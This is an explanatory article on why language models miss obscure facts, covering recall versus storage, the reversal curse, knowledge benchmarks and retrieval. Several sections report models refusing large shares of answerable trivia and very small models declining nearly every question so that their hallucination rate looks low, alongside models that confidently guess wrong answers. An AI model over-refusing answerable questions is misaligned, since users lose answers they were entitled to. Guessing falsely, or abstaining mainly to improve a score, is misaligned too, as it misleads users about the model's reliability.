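| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 13.0 |

GPT-5 had encoded about three quarters of the facts it couldn't recall even with reasoning. The Gemma models fit the compression account better, because the smallest had encoded only a seventh of the facts and the share rose steadily with model size.

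Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the scoring. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one task, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Without reasoning, GPT-5 met the second standard for about 65% of its encoded facts, but it answered the direct questions correctly for 83% of them. Someone who only wanted to know the bassist's name would therefore run into about half as many recall failures as the 65% figure implies.

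Popularity affected recall much more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Multiplying these rates gives a recall rate of 84% for all the popular facts and 60% for all the rare ones. If Gemini had encoded the rare facts as often as the popular ones, this 24-point gap would shrink by only about 3 points. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the long-tail problem has shifted from storing facts to using them.

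### Text that a model can recite but not use

In a separate 2023 study, Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately produced recall failures in small models. They trained the models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about half of those people, and tested them on the other half.

When each person had a single biography with its sentences in a fixed order, the models memorized the text but answered only 9.7% of questions correctly, according to the companion paper by Allen-Zhu and Li, and guessing common values would account for some of that. Larger models and longer training did not fix this. With five biographies per person, worded differently and with their sentences shuffled, accuracy rose above 96%.

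The cause is which words the model learns to use as a cue. If a person's birth city always follows the same name, date and phrasing, the model can predict the city from all of that text together, but a question supplies only the name. Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers on the models' activations and found that models trained on varied biographies of each person linked nearly all of the person's attributes to the name. In models trained on a single biography per person, the information was spread over the other words.

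This is the clearest evidence that a model can store a fact without being able to recall it, because the models had learned the text well and still could not answer questions about it. It also suggests another disadvantage for obscure subjects. If a bridge's opening year appears on one web page that other sites copy word for word, a model may see the text often enough to memorize it but still be unable to say when the bridge opened.

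Two other results make this less likely in practice. Adding varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one biography. Mixing questions into the main training, instead of saving them for later, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with a single biography per person.

Only someone who controls a commercial model's training data can repeat this experiment on it. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Calderon and colleagues, who compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural ones. They found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. But GPT-5 failed the direct questions for about 17% of the facts it had encoded, so turning remembered text into an answer may remain a problem for some facts.

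### Learning a fact in one direction

A model can also know who a celebrity's mother is and be unable to name the mother's famous child. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it with invented facts. They trained GPT-3 on statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. When the question followed the order of training, GPT-3 gave the right description for 50% of names and the right name for 96.7% of descriptions. When the question reversed that order, accuracy was 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively. GPT-3 did not even assign the correct name a higher probability than a random name from the training set.

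The researchers also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It identified the parent 79% of the time. When given the parents it had identified, it named the child only 33% of the time, even with ten tries. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but didn't name Cruise as her son. This second test is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often GPT-4's training text put the parent or the child first. Berglund and colleagues suspect that few sentences start with the parent.

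Calderon and colleagues interpret the reversal curse as a recall problem. In their tests, models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they chose from four options. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse multiple-choice questions than on the direct ones. The researchers infer that the models store the link in both directions.

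That inference is doubtful, since a model could pass the multiple-choice test with the forward link alone. Suppose a question asks for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and offers Tom Cruise as an option. Because his name is in the prompt, the model can recall his mother's name and match it to the question, without having to recall the son's name from the mother's.

Research on how the curse arises also suggests that the reverse link can be missing altogether. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified transformer trained on one direction only, the weights that would hold the reverse links stay at zero. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models answered in both directions about equally well once the training data contained both orders. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry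 (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that reduce the curse by making a model predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Even with these methods, the models' activations looked as though the models stored each direction separately.

Rare facts are most at risk from the reversal curse, because a fact that appears only a few times in the training data may never appear in both orders. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva et al., 2024) gives this as the reason the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens.

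Newer models still show the effect, but less strongly. Without reasoning, GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the direct order and 74% when asked in reverse. Reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's, because the facts were different and Calderon and colleagues often added details to the reverse questions so that only one answer fit.

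### Right answers that never come out

Other researchers have looked for stored facts in a model's activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. Then they scored every answer in several ways and measured knowledge as

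$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}} .$$

Some scores used only the model's output, such as the probability of the answer, or of the word "True" when the researchers asked whether the answer was correct. Another score came from a linear classifier trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the classifier than with the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 and 14% for Llama 3.

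On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. For example, when asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma 2 gave BMW a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. It never produced the correct answer, Volvo Buses, which the classifier ranked first.

Beating every wrong answer the model came up with is harder than beating three options on a multiple-choice test, so this is fairly good evidence of some stored information. But the researchers had to supply the correct answer, and a classifier might prefer it partly because it names a real company or person, while some of the wrong answers are invented names. The study didn't include larger models. An earlier paper, *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), found a milder version of the effect, in which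 the right answer was often among a model's most probable tokens even when the model replied "unsure".

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested 16 open models from 2024 and 2025, with up to 72 billion parameters, on English trivia and search questions. When they began the reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue, it corrected between a fifth and a half of its errors. They counted only answers of at least two tokens, so the hint was never the whole answer. A random first token lowered accuracy.

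A correct first token also gives away part of the answer. Someone who hears that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city starting with "P" can guess Paris without having known it. To separate recognition from guessing, Sok and colleagues gave four models both the right start and a wrong one, such as "L" for London. They matched the two starts by type of answer and by the probability the model had assigned them, and used only questions for which the right start wasn't among the model's likely candidates. The models continued the right start more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

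The models therefore had some relevant information, but not much. When the researchers tried 36 possible first characters on one Llama model and kept the answer it was most confident in, accuracy rose only slightly, because the model was usually still more confident in its original wrong answer.

### Does reasoning recover facts or improve guesses?

Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This helps even with questions that don't seem to need reasoning, such as who played bass in a band. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why by testing models with reasoning switched on and off. They used SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions generated from Wikidata, and found two mechanisms.

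The first is extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the model used the extra tokens. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

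Reasoning also helps recall because related facts act as cues. The researchers listed the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, deleted any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning, measured by how many questions the model answered correctly at least once in up to 100 tries. Filler text of the same length helped much less. In one case, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal until it was given a list of the first nine.

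That example fits either explanation. The list may have helped the model recall Birendra, but it also ruled out nine other kings, including the seventh, whom the model named when it had only filler. Measuring success over many tries also counts lucky guesses. A model that picks at random from 40 birth years for the invented footballer Leif Torvaldsnes has a 92% chance of picking the right one at least once in 100 tries.

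Other evidence points more clearly to recall. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those it hadn't encoded. The 40% to 65% range is for models trained to reason. Reasoning also made these models give the right answer more consistently, whereas wider guessing would have made their answers vary more. The Gemma 3 models with at least 4 billion parameters weren't trained this way and were only told to think step by step. This made them more likely to give the right answer at least once over repeated attempts, but less consistent. For them, reasoning may mostly have produced a wider range of guesses.

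*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve their recall.

The cues can also be wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was invented. Some of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both invented facts and wrong answers, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap, though a smaller one, when they compared different attempts at the same question.

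### How far into the long tail the facts reach

Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts they tested, but they had chosen facts that models were likely to have encoded so that they could test small models too. The facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which other websites often copy or paraphrase. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts, and the researchers dropped any for which a search found more than one possible answer.

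Even the least-viewed fifth of these pages have introductions of at least 50 words. But an artwork's dimensions or a minor bridge's opening year may appear nowhere in Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues describe their facts as relatively prominent and warn that the results may not hold for other text.

The choice of questions matters a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash had encoded 91% of the Wikipedia facts, but without reasoning it answered only 21% of SimpleQA Verified. The 21% measures recall rather than storage, so some of the missing answers may be in the weights. Until someone runs the encoding test on harder facts, there is no good reason to assume that the encoding rate stays above 90%.

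The capacity estimates also suggest that models should store nearly all of these facts. The challenge to earlier studies, which treated every wrong answer as missing knowledge, is therefore strongest for moderately well-known facts.

### Enough to recognize, too little to produce

The encoding test treats storage as a yes-or-no matter, but a model can store part of a fact. Suppose a question has *n* possible answers that seem equally likely without specific knowledge, and the weights make the right one *w* times as probable as each of the others. The model then gives the right answer with probability

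$$p = \frac{w}{w + n - 1} .$$

If *w* = 256 and there are 1,024 possible answers, a model with nothing stored would need 10 bits to identify the right one. With this trace it needs about 2.3 more bits, so the weights hold over three quarters of the information. The table shows how well the model would do with the same trace if hints reduced the number of possible answers. The numbers are illustrative.

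| | Possible answers left | Right with the trace | Right with nothing stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 1,024 | 20% | 0.1% |
| First letter given | 64 | 80% | 1.6% |
| Preceding paragraph given | 16 | 94% | 6% |
| Four options given | 4 | 99% | 25% |

This fact is encoded but not known by the standard of Calderon and colleagues. They attribute this to the question failing to bring out a fact the model holds. The same weights also fit the compression account, in which the model stores the fact with too few bits and needs the rest from the prompt.

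The popularity results would also appear if the model stored rarer facts more weakly. The paragraph in the encoding test supplies so much information that even a weakly stored fact would pass, so the difference between popular and rare facts would look small. A bare question supplies little information, so the difference would be large. Calderon and colleagues' results therefore don't show that Gemini 3 Pro stores rare facts as completely as popular ones.

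One of their checks limits how weak the traces can be. The strongest models still passed the encoding test for nearly all facts when at least 99% of the graded answers had to be right, which in practice means all of them. In the example, a model that is right 94% of the time would get all eight answers right only 63% of the time. So either the traces are stronger than the one in the example or the paragraphs leave fewer possibilities. Partial storage also can't explain the models that recited whole biographies but failed to answer questions about them.

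One could test the two accounts directly by shortening the paragraph step by step and measuring how quickly accuracy falls for rare and popular facts. If the weights hold only part of a rare fact, the model's accuracy on it should depend on how much information the remaining text supplies. If they hold all of it, a short cue that triggers recall should work even when it rules out few other answers.

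Reasoning can help in much the same way as the paragraph, because the related facts a model recalls can also narrow the possibilities. If they are narrowed to 16, the model is nearly certain to answer correctly when its weights hold a trace of the answer, but has only a 6% chance when they hold nothing. That may be why Li, in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that reasoning gives no gain on the most obscure questions.

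## How current models do on obscure questions

The Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested are too well known to show where a strong model's knowledge ends. OpenAI's SimpleQA, published in 2024, was an earlier attempt to find harder questions, but Li now lists it among the tests on which leading models are approaching the maximum score. Its corrected successor, SimpleQA Verified, is still difficult for large open models, and the base version of V4-Pro gets only 55% of the questions right. Two newer tests, Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and AA-Omniscience, cover more obscure facts.

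### Seven levels of obscurity

Li released his test in April 2026 and has since revised it. It has 1,400 questions, 200 at each of seven difficulty levels. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, all for the four easiest levels. About 82% of GPT-5's questions ended up at the first two levels regardless of the difficulty Li asked for, which suggests that a model can't write questions beyond its own knowledge.

The three hardest levels therefore draw only on databases. Some of their questions come from Wikidata and ask, for example, when a museum opened or which country a mountain is in. Others ask about computer scientists, and the model has to name the person's research field and a paper, system, institution or co-author. Naming only the field earns half a point, because a model could guess it.

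Six "landmark" models of increasing size determine each question's level. For example, a question belongs to level 4 if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third doesn't. Level 7 contains the questions that all six get wrong. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark answered them correctly and a larger one missed them. The table's last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy open models gain at each level when their size increases tenfold.

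| Level | First landmark to answer correctly | Example | Gain per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Year of the Battle of Hastings | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Research field of Peter Druschel | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 |
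| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unpublished) | Research field of Jeffrey Helt | 7.7 |
| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill (Canada) | 2.2 |

The levels measure how hard a question is for these six models, not how rarely its answer appears in training text. The year of the Battle of Hastings is widely known, but Li's rule puts it at level 3 because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got it wrong. A model whose training text never mentioned Tadekho Hill could still guess from the name that it is in Canada.

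Leading models answer almost every question at levels 1 and 2 correctly. At level 3, accuracy ranges from near zero for models with under a billion parameters to 97% for the largest open ones. The strongest models differ widely at level 6, where GPT-5.5 scores 67%, GPT-5 44% and Claude Opus 4.7 20%. At level 7, the median model scores about 8% and the best reach 22% to 28%. Li attributes part of the level 7 scores to lucky or partly informed guesses, and nine of the questions turned out to be too easy for that level.

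### Accuracy and size

A model's overall score is the average of its seven level scores, and a wrong answer counts the same as a refusal. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. With *N* as the number of parameters in billions, the line is approximately

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + 0.24 ,$$

where the 0.24 follows from his published size estimates. The line predicts 38% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 53% for one with 70 billion and 69% for one with 700 billion. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about 16 points and each doubling about 5. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy.

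The slope depends partly on Li's choice of landmarks. From the first landmark to the fifth, size increases about 2,000-fold, or 3.3 tenfold steps. Moving up four levels adds four sevenths of the total score, or 57 points, which is 17 points per tenfold step. The close fit is better evidence than the slope, because nothing in the design forces the other 88 models, from many companies, to fall near the same line.

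Li found that, among 41 mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in accuracy, while the number active for each token accounted for 41%. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that idle experts still store facts.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), by two researchers who post on the forum LessWrong as Sturb and LawrenceC, points out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters. A range that narrow can't account for much variation. In the first version of Li's study, size estimates from active parameters were typically off by a factor of 1.69, compared with 1.49 for total parameters.

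### No detectable gain at a fixed size

On many tests, newer small models match older large ones. Researchers have proposed a "Densing Law", under which the capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If the law held for facts, a new model would score as well as a model twice its size from 3.5 months earlier. With a slope of 0.149 for the models in this comparison, accuracy at a fixed size would rise each month by

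$$\frac{0.149 \times \log_{10} 2}{3.5} \approx 0.013 ,$$

or 1.3 percentage points, which adds up to about 15 points a year.

Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Accuracy at a fixed size rose by only 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), so he could not distinguish the gain from zero. His results rule out a doubling every 3.5 months, but not slower progress. At the top of the interval, accuracy would rise by 4 points a year, enough for a new model to match one 1.8 times its size from the year before.

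Sturb and LawrenceC reproduced the flat trend from the first version of the test. It held when they allowed for differences between companies and model families and left out reasoning versions and the landmark models.

Other tests show a similar contrast between facts and reasoning. Li collected published SimpleQA scores for ten open models and found a gain of 0.03 points a month at a fixed size. On GPQA Diamond, which has difficult science questions that require reasoning, scores rose by about 2 points a month. Ten models are a small sample, but the SimpleQA result is useful because its questions were chosen without Li's landmarks.

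### Do facts resist compression?

Li concludes that reasoning skills compress into fewer parameters over time, but facts don't. The claim about facts is correct for a single random fact, because no training method can reliably store it in fewer bits than it takes to specify.

But that limit implies a flat trend only if the weights already hold as many facts as they can. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that developers could fit more facts into a model of the same size by repeating useful facts more often or filtering out more junk. V4-Flash already recalls slightly more than the much larger V3.2. The flat trend is therefore better evidence of how companies trained models from 2023 to 2026 than of how many facts a model of a given size can hold.

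Li's selection of questions also favours larger models, because he discarded those that a smaller landmark model got right and a larger one got wrong. Removing the landmark models from the analysis, as Sturb and LawrenceC did, doesn't undo this selection. The hardest levels also cover a narrow range of topics, with 43% of their questions about computer scientists.

Li, the study's only author, wrote in a reply to Sturb and LawrenceC that his AI agents had produced the first version's paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed it before release. The critics flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including 86 about scientists who share a name with another researcher. Li's revised version drops 89 questions after his own check and changes the scoring. The flat trend has survived both the criticism and the revision, but an independent set of questions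 would test it better than another analysis of the same questions.

### Guessing the size of closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models. Li estimates them by running his formula in reverse. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which corresponds to about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The interval is this wide because models of the same size don't all store the same amount of knowledge. If a model scores 8 points above or below the line, the estimate changes by a factor of 3.2. When Li tested the formula on open models as if their sizes were unknown, 86% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the actual size. But it estimated 490 billion parameters for a Nemotron model that has 70 billion, and 18 billion for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. Li has very few open models above about a trillion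 parameters to check the line against.

The estimates also depend on the scoring rule, and the interval leaves out that uncertainty. The first version deducted a point for every wrong answer, but its code also raised negative level scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This removed much of small models' penalty for their many wrong guesses, and the resulting line gave very high estimates for the best models. Li's first estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion parameters. When Sturb and LawrenceC removed the zero limit and the flawed questions, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion, a figure they don't trust either. In his reply, Li listed results from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion under different reasonable choices and conceded that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

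Refusals lower the size estimates because a refusal earns no points even if the model has stored the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored only 51.1%. At level 5, the older model refused 15% of questions and the newer one 85%. Taken at face value, the scores would make Sonnet 4 about 22 times smaller. The estimate for Opus 4.8 is likewise less than a fifth of that for Opus 4.6, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. He treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds, though a refusal doesn't show whether the model has stored the answer.

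### What reasoning adds

Li compared 30 models with and without reasoning. Accuracy rose with reasoning in 18 of them, and the average gain over all 30 was 2.3 points. Reasoning helped most at levels 3 and 4 and made no difference at level 7. We would expect this if reasoning helps models recall facts but can't supply facts they never stored. OpenAI's more expensive "Pro" versions, which also do more computation for each answer, mostly scored only about one point higher than the standard ones.

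The average change is small, but results vary widely between models, from a loss of 11 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a gain of 17 for V4-Pro. Li suspects that the losses come mainly from models refusing more often when they reason. V4-Pro's accuracy at level 6 rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. It may have stored many of these obscure facts but been unable to recall them without reasoning, which would fit what Calderon and colleagues found with better-known facts. It may also have refused less often, and the published averages don't separate the two effects.

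### Obscure facts about well-known subjects

A subject's fame only roughly predicts whether models know a particular fact about it. For each question about a scientist, Li calculated the share of 140 models that answered correctly. That share averaged 7% for scientists with fewer than 100 citations and 59% for those with at least 10,000. But citations and a related measure, the h-index, together accounted for only about 35% of the variation in that share.

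Models also had more trouble with common names. At similar citation counts, they identified 23% of the researchers with common East Asian names and 45% of those with distinctive names. They identified researchers much more often if they were connected with a widely used tool or had their own Wikipedia page, probably because tutorials and documentation repeat their names.

Li found a similar pattern for places and institutions. The table groups them by how many Wikipedia language editions have an article about them and shows the average percentage of correct answers.

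| Language editions | Questions about names | Questions about founding years |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30 | 26 |
| 6–15 | 61 | 53 |
| 16 or more | 73 | 47 |

Models did much better on names than on years for the most prominent group. That group has only 39 questions, so the drop from 53% to 47% may be due to chance. The widening gap between names and years still makes sense, because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened.

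Bridges were among the hardest subjects. Based on 20 questions, models knew their opening years about 22 percentage points less often than the number of language editions would suggest. For founding years, models were 31 points below expectation on towns and 20 points above it on academic journals. Li suggests that references to journal articles repeat information about the journal, whereas a town's founding year may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia page. He didn't count mentions in training text, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

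### AA-Omniscience and its three scores

Li's scoring can't distinguish a model that admits it doesn't know from one that makes up an answer. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, was designed to tell them apart. Its first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and science (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

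A program based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, removed ambiguous ones and kept those that were hard for leading models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 is graded as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong. Models answer without search or other tools, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

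If *c* answers are correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect, and the model declines *a* questions, the three scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} .$$

The net score was called the Omniscience Index in the first version. It deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in Kalai and colleagues' scheme.

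When *AA-Omniscience* launched, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones. The best accuracy on the first version rose to 57% by April 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first. By mid-September, the benchmark's page listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67% accuracy, and GPT-6 Astra had the best net score, 44. Li's flat trend applies to models of a fixed size, and the companies don't say how large these models are, so these gains don't contradict it.

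In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it without having become worse, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gives these leaders:

| Score | Best model | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
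| Accuracy (highest setting of each model) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | Not among the listed leaders |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

The 4% hallucination rate is Gemini 4 Argon's, not Carbon's. Judging from its net score and hallucination rate, Carbon answers about 59 of every 100 questions correctly and 4 or 5 wrongly, and declines or only partly answers the rest. Fable 5.1 answers 68 correctly and 22 wrongly. Fable 5.1 scores higher if errors carry no penalty, but with a three-point penalty for each error, which matches a 75% confidence threshold, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 only 2.

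Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions, so developers could train on them. Across 86 models, average net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points, so there is no sign that this has inflated the results. All the questions in the benchmark's first version were in English, and many of its sources came from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Using GPT-5 to write the questions may also have favoured related models.

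### How a tiny model gets a low hallucination rate

A hallucination rate of 4% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that 4% of its answers are false. The table shows three invented models that each get 100 questions and give no partly correct answers.

| | Large and cautious | Tiny and cautious | Large and willing to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
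| Correct | 50 | 1 | 90 |
| Wrong | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Declined | 48 | 95 | 2 |
| Hallucination rate | 2/50 = 4% | 4/99 = 4% | 8/10 = 80% |
| Wrong among answers given | 2/52 = 4% | 4/5 = 80% | 8/98 = 8% |
| Net score | 48 | −3 | 82 |

The two cautious models have the same hallucination rate, but four out of five answers from the tiny one are false. The model with the 80% hallucination rate is right 92% of the time when it answers. The second-to-last row of the table shows how far a user can trust an answer, which none of the three official scores gives directly.

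Real models show the same effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that MiniCPM5-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, attempted only 29% of the questions on the first version and answered 8% of all the questions correctly. Its net score of −12 implies that it gave about 20 wrong answers per hundred questions. Its hallucination rate was 22%, but about 70% of its answers were wrong. By the same arithmetic, Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of about 73% on that version, but only about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

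MiniCPM5-1B, which is smaller still, had the lowest hallucination rate on the September page, at 1%. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a net score of −1 for the model, the highest in its size class, and attributed this to the model declining most questions. If both figures describe the same settings, it answered at most about 1% of questions correctly. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that net score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models at launch.

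### Size, familiarity and willingness to guess

Larger open models answer more questions correctly on both Li's test and AA-Omniscience, but they don't consistently guess less. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less often. Claude 4.5 Haiku also had a better net score than GPT-5, although Haiku's accuracy was only 16%.

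Li measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of refusing at his three hardest levels. The rate was 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, but only 3% to 4% for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5. It was 89% to 97% for Google's small Gemma models and averaged 11% for Claude models. The large drop from GPT-4.1 to the small GPT-5 models suggests that training has more influence than size on whether a model guesses.

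The kind of question matters too. On Li's hardest levels, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a wrong answer in 10% of the cases where it didn't give a correct one. The Decoder reported 50% for the preview version on AA-Omniscience. Different instructions and settings may explain some of this gap. But many of Li's hard questions name a person or place that may never have appeared in the model's training data, whereas AA-Omniscience often asks for an exact detail about a familiar subject, such as the heating value of coke. If familiarity suppresses refusals, as it does in Claude 3.5 Haiku, models would guess more often on questions about familiar subjects.

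## Remedies and their limits

A model may get a niche question wrong because its weights don't hold the fact, because it can't recall it, or because it guesses when it should decline. Search supplies the fact from outside the weights. Lookup memories add storage that takes little compute to use, changes to the training data give rare facts more of the existing storage, and abstention training trains the model to decline when it lacks a fact. Developers can also build larger models, but on Li's test a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by only about 16 points.

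### Looking the answer up

*Retrieval* means finding relevant text and adding it to the prompt. Software first cuts a collection such as Wikipedia into passages and indexes them. When someone asks where the footballer Leif Torvaldsnes was born, a retriever scores the passages for relevance, and the software puts the best few before the question. The model then answers from the combined text, so it only has to find the birthplace in a passage and doesn't need to have stored it. Guo and Li point out that the memory limit in their theorem no longer constrains a system that has storage outside the weights.

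The retriever can score passages in two main ways. BM25, a standard formula, looks for words that the question and the passage share, and gives rare words more weight. A *dense retriever* uses neural networks to turn texts into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It scores a passage *p* for a question *q* by

$$f(q,p) = E_Q(q)\cdot E_P(p),$$

where *E<sub>Q</sub>* and *E<sub>P</sub>* are the networks that encode questions and passages. This lets it match "Who wrote it?" with a passage that says "author", which BM25 would miss.

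But a dense retriever also learns from text, and it handles rare names badly for much the same reason that language models do. It may fail to tell John X from John XIX. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on PopQA, the set of questions about mostly obscure subjects. The table shows how often at least one of the top ten passages contained the answer. Long-tail subjects have a frequency of 10 to 100, and frequent ones more than 10,000.

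| Retriever | Long-tail | Infrequent | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 |
| Contriever (dense) | 52.3 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| NV-Embed (dense, larger) | 55.0 | 63.5 | 89.9 |
| RPDR (Contriever, retrained) | 74.5 | 76.8 | 81.3 |

To retrain the retriever, Zhang and colleagues used Wikidata to generate questions about unpopular subjects. They had a second network reconstruct each question from its vector and kept the questions it reconstructed well, because they expected a retriever to learn those more easily. GPT-3.5's accuracy on long-tail questions was 11.7 percentage points higher with the retrained retriever than with the original.

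Most of the improvement probably came from training on questions like those in the test. The generated questions followed templates similar to PopQA's, and training on a random selection of them already raised the long-tail score from 52.3% to 66.8%. On EntityQuestions, the other test set, the retrained retriever led BM25 by only about 6 points. The retriever still had trouble with unusual spellings, so the researchers sent some questions to BM25 instead. The measure is also generous because it counts any passage that contains the answer, even one that mentions "red" without saying what colour the subject is.

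A retriever can't find a fact that isn't in its collection. A model can also misread what it finds. In HalluHard, about 30% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims still failed the check with search on.

### Searching only for unpopular subjects

Retrieval can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Not to Trust Language Models* gave GPT-3 Contriever's top-ranked Wikipedia paragraph for each PopQA question and compared the resulting answers with its closed-book answers.

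| | Right with the paragraph | Wrong with the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Giving GPT-3 a retrieved paragraph raised its accuracy from 34% to 41%, but for one question in ten the paragraph turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In those cases, the paragraph contained the correct answer only 14% of the time. Retrieval failures also explain most of the remaining errors, since the paragraph lacked the answer in almost nine out of ten cases where GPT-3 was given one and still answered wrongly.

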